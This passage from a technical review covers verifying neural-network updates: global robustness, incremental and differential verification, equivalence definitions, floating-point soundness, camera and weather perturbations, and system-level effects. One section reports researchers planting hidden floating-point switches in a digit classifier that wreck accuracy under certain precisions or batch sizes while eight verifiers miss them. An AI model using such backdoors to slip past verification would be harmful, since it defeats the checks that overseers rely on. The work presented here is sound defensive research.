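Athavale and colleagues answer the objection with a property that holds for all inputs at once. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between classes, and two inputs just either side of it get different answers however close they are. The property therefore cannot simply require every pair of inputs within ε of each other to get the same answer.

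Earlier work by Athavale and others therefore restricted the property to inputs for which the network's confidence in its answer is above a threshold τ. In this asymmetric version, if one input has confidence above τ, every input within ε of it must get the same answer. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a weaker, symmetric version, in which two inputs within ε of each other must get the same answer if both have confidence above τ.

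They give the example of a network that classifies a picture of a dog as a dog with 95% confidence. After a few pixels are changed, it classifies the picture as a cat with 60% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version makes sense if the product rejects answers with less than 80% confidence, for instance by passing them to a person.

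A classifier with a single input x illustrates the difference. Suppose it answers "stop" when x is at least zero and "give way" otherwise, and its confidence reaches 75% at about 1.1 on one side and −1.1 on the other. Confident "stop" and "give way" inputs are at least 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for a tolerance of 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because the input −0.4 is only 1.5 away from 1.1, a confident "stop", but gets "give way" with about 60% confidence.

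The asymmetric version is more useful in operation. Once a verifier has proved it, the network is locally robust around any new input whose confidence is above the threshold. A car could check the confidence of each answer as it drives.

Proving such a property is harder than proving local robustness because the verifier has to follow two inputs through the network together. If it treats them as independent, it loses the fact that they are close. If it uses the same unknown for both, it covers only identical inputs. Athavale and colleagues give the two inputs one shared unknown and a small separate one each. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, they write

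first input = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b
second input = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c range from −1 to 1. Each input can then take any value from 0 to 1, but the difference, 0.05b − 0.05c, is never more than 0.1. Their tool, TwoSafe, carries this difference through the network alongside the two inputs.

According to Athavale and colleagues, the best earlier method handled networks with 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe can handle one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. The test networks include one that recognises human activities from 561 measurements from a wearable device, and one that classifies particles at CERN. These networks are useful but much smaller than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP.

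Global robustness also does not show that the answers are right. A classifier that answers "stop" to every picture with 99% confidence satisfies both versions of the property. A network may also be confident and wrong about a sign in fog, and give the same wrong answer for all similar pictures. The proof does not depend on chosen points, but the manufacturer still needs labelled samples from the road to measure how often confident answers are correct and how often the confidence is too low for the guarantee to apply.

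## Proofs about a changed version

A robustness proof relies on the weights of one network. After an update, the proof still holds for the baseline, but nobody has yet proved the candidate robust.

Even a small change can make a proved property false. The example network in the previous section had the margin m = h1 − 0.5 × h2. Its lowest value was 0.1 when each coordinate of the input (1, 0) could change by up to 0.2. Suppose an update raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.65. Both ReLUs still pass their inputs through unchanged, so the candidate's margin is

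m = (x1 − x2) − 0.65 × (x1 + x2) = 0.35 × x1 − 1.65 × x2

At (1, 0) the margin is 0.35, so the candidate passes a regression test on that input. At (0.8, 0.2), which is also in the perturbation set, the margin is 0.28 − 0.33 = −0.05, so the candidate gives the wrong answer.

The failing inputs fill a triangle in one corner of the set, with sides of about 0.143 and 0.030. The triangle covers 1.35% of the set's area, so 100 uniformly random perturbations would all miss it about 26% of the time (0.9865^100). PGD would find it quickly because the margin is linear here and the gradient leads straight to the corner, but PGD might not find such a region quickly in a larger network.

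A team can run the verifier again from scratch, but if a regression suite has 1,500 proved images and each proof takes five minutes, every candidate needs more than five days of computing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse the old proof or to limit how far the two versions can differ.

### Small changes to the last layer

Sometimes a single division is enough. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, consider updates that change only the last layer, as when a team fine-tunes that layer and freezes the rest. They prove that the old proof carries over if the change is small enough. For the example network, the limit is

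largest safe change = lowest proved margin ÷ largest size of the hidden outputs = 0.1 ÷ 1.72 = 0.058

"Size" here means the square root of the sum of the squares. The hidden outputs are largest at (1.2, −0.2), where h1 is 1.4 and h2 is 1.0.

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.55 is a change of 0.05, which is within the limit, so the candidate needs no new proof. Raising it to 0.58 exceeds the limit, although the candidate would still be robust, with a lowest margin of 0.02. The limit is stricter than this case requires because it covers the worst combination of changes to both output weights.

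### Reusing the old case splits

Most updates change more than the last layer. Incremental verification proves an old property of a changed network by reusing work from the earlier proof. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool for incremental verification, on top of branch and bound.

The case splits form a tree, with the whole problem at the root and the proved cases as its leaves. In the earlier proof around (1, −1), the root had a bound of −0.25, which proved nothing. The two leaves, one for each sign of x1 + x2, had bounds of 0.2.

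If the weight rises to 0.55, a verifier that starts from scratch again calculates an inconclusive bound for the whole set (−0.295), then splits the problem and proves both cases. A verifier that starts from the old leaves calculates only the bounds for the two cases. This is still a complete proof for the candidate, because the two cases together cover every input. The verifier uses the old proof only to decide how to divide the problem. If a leaf no longer has a positive bound, the verifier splits it further or finds a counterexample.

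IVAN also improves the tree before using it. It gives each split a score, which is the smaller of the two gains in the bound. If a split raises the bound from −7 to −6 in one case and to 1 in the other, the score is 1. IVAN removes splits that score below a threshold θ. Where it removes one, it keeps the branch whose bound had changed less, attaches it directly to the parent and discards the other branch. For any further splits, it ranks the ReLUs by

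new score = α × (verifier's usual estimate) + (1 − α) × (average observed gain − θ)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the usual estimate gets.

In Ugare and colleagues' example network of four ReLUs, verifying the updated version from scratch takes nine bound calculations, starting from the leaves of the old tree takes five, and starting from the pruned tree takes three.

The main experiments with the verifier IVAN used small networks that were updated by storing their weights in 16 or 8 bits. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as the baseline on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The baseline for image classifiers calculated bounds by linear programming and split ReLUs, while the one for ACAS Xu, RefineZono, divided the input ranges instead. Both baselines verified every new version from scratch.

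The table gives the total time for verifying the image classifiers from scratch divided by the total time with IVAN, so a value below 1 means that IVAN was slower. For the last three columns, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random instead of compressing the network.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | Weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
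| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN sped up difficult cases the most. It took 1.7 seconds on one that took the baseline verifier 75.5, because pruning had cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28. Easy cases sped up little or became slightly slower, but they took little time anyway. IVAN also settled 13 cases on which the baseline verifier ran out of time.

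IVAN was slower on four of the five networks when the weights were randomly changed by 10%, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. IVAN therefore works best for compression and light fine-tuning. Retraining from a new random start would probably make the old tree useless, since a given ReLU may then respond to something different.

The baseline verifiers are also several years old. A team still using one might gain more by switching to a current GPU-based verifier than by reusing old trees.

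Das and colleagues cite two later incremental methods. The 2024 method is for randomised smoothing. The 2025 method is for complete verifiers and directs the search towards cases likely to contain a counterexample.

Smoothing has no tree to reuse, but the baseline's votes can reduce the number of noisy copies needed to check the candidate. If the baseline answers "stop" on at least a share p of noisy copies, and the two versions disagree on at most a share q, the candidate answers "stop" on at least p − q. Suppose the baseline answered "stop" on 80,000 of 100,000 copies, which gives p = 79.8% with 95% confidence. The tester then runs both versions on 1,000 new copies and finds no disagreements, which gives q = 0.3%, also with 95% confidence. The candidate's share is therefore at least 79.5%, with at least 90% confidence. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.21. Measuring the candidate's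 share directly with the same precision would take about 10,000 copies. The saving shrinks as the versions disagree more often.

### Proof templates

A verifier can also store bounds from the middle of a network. A proof template is a box of values at one layer for which the verifier has already proved that the final answer is right. For a new problem, the verifier calculates bounds only up to that layer. If those bounds fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

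In the example network, a template could allow h1 to lie between 0.6 and 1.4 and h2 between 0.6 and 1.1. The lowest margin in this box is 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.05. If a tester checks the input (0.9, 0) with changes of up to 0.1, both hidden units lie between 0.7 and 1.1. This range is inside the box, so the network is robust to these changes.

An update can invalidate the template. With a weight of 0.55, the lowest margin in the box is 0.6 − 0.605 = −0.005. The verifier could lower the limit on h2 to 1.05 to make the margin positive again, but the problem at (0.9, 0) would no longer fit. According to Das and colleagues, a 2022 method by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic transforms templates to work on approximate versions of a network.

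Das and colleagues studied when templates save time. Their model of the cost comes down to

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 + overhead − share of problems that match × share of layers skipped)

The overhead is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of verification time without them. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template is at the third, and the overhead is 10%. If half of the problems match, the speedup is 1 ÷ (1.1 − 0.5 × 4/7), or 1.23. If none match, it is 0.91, a slowdown. The templates break even when 17.5% of the problems match.

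Unstable ReLUs limit how many problems one template can match. A template that covers several problems must allow every ReLU that is unstable in any of them to be unstable, so if different problems make different ReLUs unstable, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measured matches in networks trained by six methods and found that certified training generally produced more than standard training. Problems also matched more often at later layers, but a match there skips fewer layers.

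The FastCert tool tries out templates on 200 sample problems per image and uses only those that should save time. Its tests used problems in which an attacker may change a few pixels to any value. A single digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, and even verifiers that check many sets together can have tens of thousands of problems to solve per image. The tests covered 48 combinations of network, problem generator and type of bound, with up to 75,000 problems per image.

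An earlier policy, which always placed one template at each of two fixed layers, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast in favourable cases and 1–14% slower in unfavourable ones. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as that policy. Across its 48 results, it averaged about 1.24 times the speed of verification without templates. Where templates could not help, sampling slowed it by only 1.6% on average.

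All these figures come from many problems on one unchanged network. They show that templates can fail even without an update, but not how much time templates would save on a new version.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

Differential verification means trying to prove a bound on how far the outputs of two networks can differ. If the baseline's lowest margin is already known, such a bound may be enough to prove the candidate robust.

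When an update raises the weight in the example from 0.5 to 0.55, the margin changes by

candidate's margin − baseline's margin = −0.05 × h2

Around (1, 0), h2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the change in the margin lies between −0.07 and −0.03. The baseline's margin is at least 0.1, so the candidate's is at least 0.03. The candidate's true minimum margin is 0.05.

Analysing the two versions separately gives a much looser bound on the difference between their margins. Interval propagation puts the baseline's margin between −0.1 and 1.1 and the candidate's between −0.17 and 1.07. Subtracting the baseline's interval from the candidate's gives a difference between −1.27 and 1.17. This range is wide because the calculation ignores that both versions receive the same input.

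The differential bound can also fail to prove a true property. With a weight of 0.58, the change may be as low as −0.112, which gives a lower bound of −0.012 on the candidate's margin, although its true minimum is 0.02. The bound is too low because it adds the minima of the baseline's margin and the change, which occur at different inputs. The verifier then has to divide the input set or analyse the candidate directly.

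If an update changes several layers, the verifier follows the difference through both networks together. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, give the rule for a layer's weighted sums:

new difference = (baseline's weights × difference so far) + (change in weights × candidate's values)

If the next ReLU passes both versions' values through, the difference between them stays the same. If it blocks both, the difference becomes zero. If it is unstable in both, the verifier has to approximate, and these approximations build up over the layers.

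ReluDiff introduced this approach in 2020, using intervals whose bounds are formulas, and NeuroDiff soon made it more precise. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes instead. Both networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the approximation error by splitting on the sign of the difference between the inputs to two copies of a ReLU. For example, if the inputs differ by between −0.2 and 0.2, the usual approximation allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.1 even when the inputs are equal. The paper's tool, SABRE, treats positive and negative differences as separate cases. In both cases, the output difference lies between zero and the input difference, so equal inputs always give equal outputs.

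Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, including some with road-sign classifiers. It solved more problems, and solved them faster, than methods that split one copy's ReLU at a time. It is still incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine its size.

The tests concerned global robustness, in which one network receives two similar inputs. The split is also valid when two networks receive the same input, so it could in principle help compare versions.

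### Three definitions of equivalence

A team that has compressed a network may want to prove that it still behaves as before over a whole region of inputs. Teuber and colleagues consider three definitions, with f₁ as the baseline and f₂ as the candidate:

- **ε-equivalence:** the outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the region, or |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| < ε. Here ε limits the change in the outputs, not in the inputs.
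- **Top-1 equivalence:** both networks give the highest score to the same class for every input in the region.
- **δ-top-1 equivalence:** both networks choose the same class for every input in the region on which the baseline's confidence is at least δ.

ε-equivalence suits a network whose output is a number, such as a steering angle. For a classifier it can be too weak, since a tiny change reverses a near tie, and also too strict. If an update doubled every score, the classifier would make exactly the same decisions, but the outputs might differ by a large amount.

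Top-1 equivalence rules out negative flips throughout the region, provided the correct answers have not changed. But it is hard to prove, and Teuber and colleagues found that differential bounds slowed verification. At some inputs, the baseline's top class barely leads the next one. If the bound allows that lead to shrink by even 0.07, the verifier cannot rule out a change of class.

Restricting the property to confident inputs solves this problem. A confidence of 90% leaves at most 10% for any other class, so the top class is at least nine times as probable as each rival. Under softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into confidences, its score must lead by at least

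ln(δ ÷ (1 − δ)) = ln 9 = 2.2

If the differential bound shows that no lead can shrink by more than 2, the candidate must choose the same class.

This condition on the scores is exact for two classes, but with ten it also admits inputs on which the baseline's confidence is only 50%, when the other nine classes share the rest equally. At δ = 99%, the lowest confidence admitted is about 92%. Because of these extra inputs, the verifier has to prove more than the definition requires, and may fail for that reason.

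Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on networks with some units or connections removed, some of which were then trained further. The speedups are medians over the cases that both tools solved.

| Property and networks | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| ε-equivalence, digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 (may be inflated) |
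| ε-equivalence, ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| ε-equivalence, digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| δ-top-1 equivalence, particle physics | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 324.5 |

NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so its rows come from a separate comparison. VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on the digit networks (62 against 110). A team could therefore run a strong attack first and try to prove equivalence only if the attack finds nothing.

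A guarantee with a high δ may cover very few of the inputs that occur in use. In the particle-physics test, three of the guarantees from α,β-CROWN applied only where the baseline's confidence was at least 99.99999%, and VeryDiff could do no better on those networks. A team can measure the coverage by running the baseline on a sample of inputs from operation and counting those with a confidence of at least δ.

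These methods are also still limited to small networks. The largest in IVAN's tests had 9,508 neurons. For an LLM, the closest available result is a proof that two programs perform the same calculation with the same weights, which does not help once the weights change.

### Proofs over a range of weights

A team can also prove a property before the candidate exists. In the example network, the lowest margin around (1, 0) is 0.6 − w for any weight w between 0 and 1. One proof therefore shows that this margin is at least 0.02 for every candidate with w from 0.4 to 0.58.

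NNV3 includes a method of this kind, called ModelStar. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, varying the weights of one layer at a time. Rounding to 8 bits moves a weight by up to about 0.2% of the layer's range. When the weights in one layer could vary by up to that much, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 test images would still get the right answer. An older method, which did not allow each weight to vary independently, proved this for 13. Both methods use over-approximation, so the images they could not verify may or may not still get the right answer.

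The proof covers rounding of the weights, but an 8-bit chip may also round the intermediate results, and ModelStar does not yet model that arithmetic. ModelStar also becomes slow when a wide layer or several layers vary. Its calculation of the varied layer's outputs is exact only for a single fixed input and one varied layer.

A team that compresses one network for several products may save more work with a proof over a range of weights than with incremental verification, because one proof covers every version within the range. These ranges are narrow, however, and retraining usually moves weights well outside them.

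### Versions that are meant to differ

Equivalence is the wrong goal for most retrained models. The road-sign baseline got 100 of its 2,000 images wrong, and the candidate corrected 60 of them. A candidate top-1 equivalent to the baseline on all the images would have repeated all 100 mistakes. Teuber and colleagues note that equivalence over large regions is typically impossible even for pruned networks, because pruning always changes some answers.

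Requiring equivalence only where the baseline is confident can still rule out corrections. If the baseline classifies a snow-covered stop sign as "give way" with 95% confidence, an update that corrects the error violates δ-top-1 equivalence at δ = 90%. Using this definition means assuming that the baseline's confident predictions are correct, so the team should first check them on labelled data.

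Sometimes a team can describe the inputs that an update should affect, as Usama and Qadir require developers to do before training. For a small control network, the description may be a simple range. For example, if an update to a collision-avoidance network should change its advice only below a certain altitude, a verifier can try to prove that the old and new versions behave the same above it. This does not work for the road-sign classifier, because nobody can describe "signs covered in snow" as a range of pixel values.

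What the manufacturer can do is try to prove the original requirement again for the candidate. Suppose the verifier had proved the baseline right and robust on 1,500 of the 2,000 images. The manufacturer runs the same verifier on the candidate for those images, with the same perturbation set and the same time limit, and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Result for the candidate | Images |
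|---|---|
| Proved | 1,430 |
| Counterexample found | 25 |
| Undecided | 45 |

The 25 counterexamples are definite regressions, since the baseline provably had no error in those perturbation sets. The 45 undecided images may or may not be regressions, so the true number is between 25 and 70, or 1.7% to 4.7% of the 1,500 images. An attack alone would give only the lower figure. The manufacturer can narrow the range by giving the verifier more time on the undecided images, starting with those on which a mistake would be most dangerous.

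## Whether component results hold in the integrated system

Suppose a verifier has proved that the updated road-sign classifier is correct and robust on 1,430 images. To conclude that the car will stop at signs like these, the manufacturer must assume that the program in the car computes the same function the verifier analysed, that the perturbation sets include the changes that will occur in the camera's images, and that correct classifications lead to correct braking. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the proofs are correct.

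AMLAS, the safety guidance introduced at the start, requires engineers who test a component away from its target system to show that the test platform and environment sufficiently represent the operational platform. Engineers who rely on a proof must show that the formal model sufficiently represents the learned model's behaviour, and that the proof's assumptions about the system and its surroundings hold. Hawkins and colleagues do not explain in detail how to meet either requirement.

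### Exact proofs and programs that round

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The deployed program rounds, and the order in which it adds numbers may depend on the hardware and the batch size. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which requires a verifier's bounds to contain the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which requires them to contain every output the deployed program can produce.

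Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own arithmetic by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits then contain the exact result, but may not contain the rounded result of adding the same numbers in another order. For example, a neuron might add up four ones and 16,777,216, then subtract 16,777,216. A verifier that adds the ones first will prove that the neuron always outputs 4. On a chip that starts with the large number, rounding in FP32 removes each 1, and the neuron outputs 0.

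An attacker can use such a neuron as a hidden switch. Szász and colleagues built switches into a classifier of handwritten digits that made it give wrong answers in some environments. One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time but 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

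Szász and colleagues then tried ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed the switch that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest of three switches that depended on the order of addition, a longer version of the sum above. That switch never went off in the eight environments the researchers tested, but some orders of addition do set it off, so a practically sound verifier would have had to allow for it.

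Somebody has to plant such a switch, so these results matter most to a team that receives its network from a supplier it does not fully trust. For ordinary networks, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the danger to be much smaller. He studied a certifier that accepts an image if

margin > L × ε

where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and L is an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the image changes. For three normally trained classifiers in FP32, he attacked every test image that the certifier had accepted, with ε at its usual value of between 0.141 and 0.3. He found no counterexample among ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values. On specially constructed inputs he did find some, but only for values of ε of about two millionths or less.

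The certificates held because most images passed by a wide margin and the rounding errors were tiny. The certifier checks the margin but not the rounding errors. To show this, Murray added a million to the output of every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the effect again. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in FP32, adding such a large number to a small one loses the small one's last digits. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the attack now found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, it found counterexamples for 370 of the accepted images (7.9%).

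Murray's remedy is to add an allowance D for rounding:

margin > L × ε + D

An image with a margin of 0.50 and an L × ε of 0.36 passes if D is 0.05 but fails if D is 0.20. D is either a worst-case value or a smaller value based partly on measurements of the same network running in 64-bit arithmetic. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier accepted.

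| Data set | No allowance | Worst-case allowance | Measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The allowance therefore reduces what the method can certify only slightly on the easier tasks, but considerably on the hardest. In 16-bit arithmetic, the allowance becomes so large that the method certifies nothing, so it can't be used with the formats many LLMs run in. The method also assumes that the chip rounds in the standard way after each operation, which chips that merge several operations into one may not do.

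Comparing the deployed program's scores with stored reference scores takes less work but proves less. If no score differs from a 64-bit reference by more than 0.01, the differences are too small to cancel a proven minimum margin of 0.1 on the inputs compared. A proof can also be practically sound if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier matches that order, precision and rounding exactly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option because its rounding error has a known limit.

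### Verifying the code itself

General-purpose software verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in C programs, already model rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on neural network code.

One of their examples of what such tools can catch involves the SoftSign function, x ÷ (|x| + 1). Mathematically, the function always rises as x rises, but in FP32 it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x that is about 0.000003 larger. A proof that relies on the function never falling would therefore not hold for the program.

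The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 tasks, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3% and none on the rest. The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts but also reported 121 faults that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous kind of mistake. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. Its 2026 version also gave no incorrect verdicts but solved only 114 tasks.

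The software verifiers did best on single layers, giving correct verdicts on 42% of the tasks. For networks from the VNN-COMP competition, which had at most a few hundred neurons, the rate was 3% in one group and zero in the other. In another group, where the networks had two main layers, ESBMC found some counterexamples but proved nothing when the layers had more than four units. Software verifiers can therefore check an activation function or a single layer, but they can't yet check a network as large as a road-sign classifier.

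Known counterexamples usually remain valid when a network is implemented in code. When Manino and colleagues translated the VNN-COMP networks into C, the counterexamples remained valid for 206 of 208 properties. Delseny and colleagues' white paper on certification does not cover the effects of floating-point arithmetic, so a team that follows it has to deal with them separately.

### Pixel limits and physical changes

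Even a robustness proof that holds for the running program covers only the set of perturbations it was proved for. Hawkins and colleagues remark that knowing a network tolerates changes of up to 0.06 in each pixel value does little to show how it will behave in rain. A raindrop on the lens may change a few hundred pixels by far more than that and leave the rest unchanged.

The usual set is also too broad in another way, because it lets every pixel change independently. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) points out that an attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's view to exploit this. A more realistic attack is a sticker on the sign, which changes one small region, possibly by a lot.

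Making the perturbation set larger does not solve the problem. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by about 0.06 degrees shifts the picture by one pixel. A pixel at the edge of a black digit on a speed-limit sign may then change from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A set that allows every pixel to change by 1 contains all possible images, including those of other signs, so no useful classifier can be robust on it.

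Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, instead define the set by the camera's movement. For a flat object such as a road sign, a formula called a homography gives the position of each point in the new picture from its position in the old one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of one degree shifts a point at the centre by about 17 pixels and one 500 pixels to the side by about 22, so the picture is distorted as well as moved. The method then works as follows:

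1. Choose a range of movements, such as a turn of up to ten degrees, and divide it into smaller ranges.
2. For each pixel, calculate its value at some sample angles and fit straight lines below and above those values.
3. Work out how fast the value can change between samples, and move the lines apart until they must enclose it everywhere.
4. Give the lines to a verifier, which checks whether any picture between them changes the answer.

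The proof then concerns an angle, which an engineer can compare with how much a camera can move in its mount. Durand and colleagues report that some VNN-COMP networks are systematically vulnerable to such movements, as is a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing comes between the camera and the sign.

Weather is harder because, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, there is no comparable formula for snow. It uses a second network to generate the changes, as does the VNN-COMP benchmark with slanted digits. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) describes rain by physical parameters, including drops of several sizes and patches of uneven light, and searches for settings that mislead models that interpret images.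 The search gives a tester more believable counterexamples but does not prove that a model is robust.

A new camera or mount can cause much larger losses than the perturbations that verifiers usually consider. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Toyota and the University of North Texas, tested a published object detector on a vehicle with five cameras. Even with the correct positions and angles of the new cameras, the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false alarms, was only 0.041. The network had learned where things appear in the old cameras' images, and a camera mounted higher shows the same patch of road at a different row. The new cameras also took images at a different rate, which changed how much time the network's memory covered. Correcting for both differences, without changing any weights, raised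 the score to 0.420.

Other driving software shows similar dependence on its original cameras. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) attributes most of one model's drop in performance after a change of viewpoint to the 3D positions the model calculates from the camera's placement. *MapLightning* (2026) adds errors to the recorded positions and angles of the cameras. One road-mapping method's score fell from 26.7 out of 100 to 12.8 with angle errors and to 7.5 with position errors. The paper's own method lost nothing, but the test could not have harmed it, because the method does not use those records and the images stayed the same. Physically moving a camera also changes its images, and only recordings from the moved camera can show whether a method copes with that change.

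### Errors that the system absorbs

A wrong answer from the component need not cause a system failure. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame. The car therefore uses the majority result from several consecutive frames.

If the detector is right on 80% of frames, errors are independent and the car uses five frames, the majority is right with probability

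0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94.2%

If a detector is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine frames is right 98.0% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, because the cause of an error, such as a pedestrian's dark coat, is usually still present in the next frame. If the detector gets either every frame right or every frame wrong, the majority vote is still right only 80% of the time.

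An update can improve a component but harm the system that uses it. Suppose a system takes a majority vote over five frames. The baseline is right on 80% of frames, with independent errors, and the candidate is right on 90%, but each of its errors lasts for all five frames. The vote is wrong 5.8% of the time with the baseline and 10% with the candidate. A regression suite of single images would show a ten-point gain in accuracy. Testers need sequences of frames to find the loss, and they must compare the two versions after the vote.

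### Software and people adapted to old errors

The rest of the system may also rely on the baseline's mistakes. Suppose the road-sign detector places every stop sign one metre too near, which is within the 1.2-metre error its requirement allows. A programmer notices that the car stops short and adds a metre in the braking software. The candidate detector then gets the distance exactly right and improves on every measure in its own test suite, but the car now stops a metre past the line.

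In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned against training one model to correct another's output. Improving the corrected model can then make the whole system worse, so a team can end up unable to improve any part separately.

*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* reports that replacing only a driving model's depth estimator, Metric3D, with DA3 made performance worse. Adding another module made the drop smaller. The driving model may have depended on the old estimator, but the drop could have other causes. Prompts can depend on an old model in the same way, as the update to gpt-3.5-turbo showed.

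The people who use an AI system also adapt to its behavior. Suppose a program that reads X-rays is always wrong on patients with metal implants, who make up 10% of the total, and always right on the rest. Radiologists learn to ignore it for patients with implants and get 80% of them right themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still reduce its users' performance, because the system behaves differently from what they have learned to expect.

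Before the update: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%

An update raises the program's accuracy from 90% to 95%, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all patients, but the radiologists keep their old habit.

After the update: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

The program's accuracy rose by five points, but the hospital's fell by four and a half because of negative flips among patients for whom the radiologists had good reason to trust the program. This is a practical reason to count negative flips even when accuracy rises, and to tell users where a new version makes different mistakes.

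### Recorded inputs and closed loops

Most regression suites replay recorded inputs, so the component's output has no effect on the next input. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs control the system and so change later inputs. For example, if a car's sign detector misses a sign, the car does not slow down, and the next image shows the sign closer than it would be in the recording.

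The version of a component that does better when tested alone can do worse in the integrated system. Zhu and colleagues at Toyota further trained a published planner, a network that predicts the path a car should follow. They did this in the conventional way, training it first to imitate human drivers and then to achieve a high score for its predicted paths.

| Test | Before further training | After |
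|---|---|---|
| Open-loop score | 0.698 | 0.809 |
| Closed-loop success rate | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Closed-loop collision rate | 4.4% | 12.2% |

A team that tested only on recordings would have released a planner that crashed nearly three times as often. Zhu and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that the score judges the whole predicted path, but the car follows only the beginning before the planner makes a new one. If every plan starts by going 0.2 metres per second too fast and corrects this later, each plan scores well overall, but the car never reaches the correction. After ten plans it may be going 2 metres per second too fast.

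Recordings can also reveal the action the planner is supposed to choose. The planner, trained on human driving, learned to use the car's current acceleration as a clue. In a recording, the acceleration shows when the human driver has already begun to brake, so the planner can slow down without reacting to the scene. When the planner is driving, no human brakes first, so it doesn't have this clue. The researchers removed the clue by setting the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest.

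Their own training method combines elements of both kinds of test. It keeps the recorded pictures but updates the car's speed and position according to the planner's decisions. This took a nineteenth of the computation needed to generate new video for every run, and the resulting planner succeeded in 95.2% of closed-loop tests. The method works for a few seconds, while the car is still close to where the recording car was, so it could not show what happens after a wrong turn.

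These results come from one planner, and the closed-loop tests ran on video generated by another model rather than on a real road. They show that the two kinds of test can rank versions in opposite orders, but not how often this happens.

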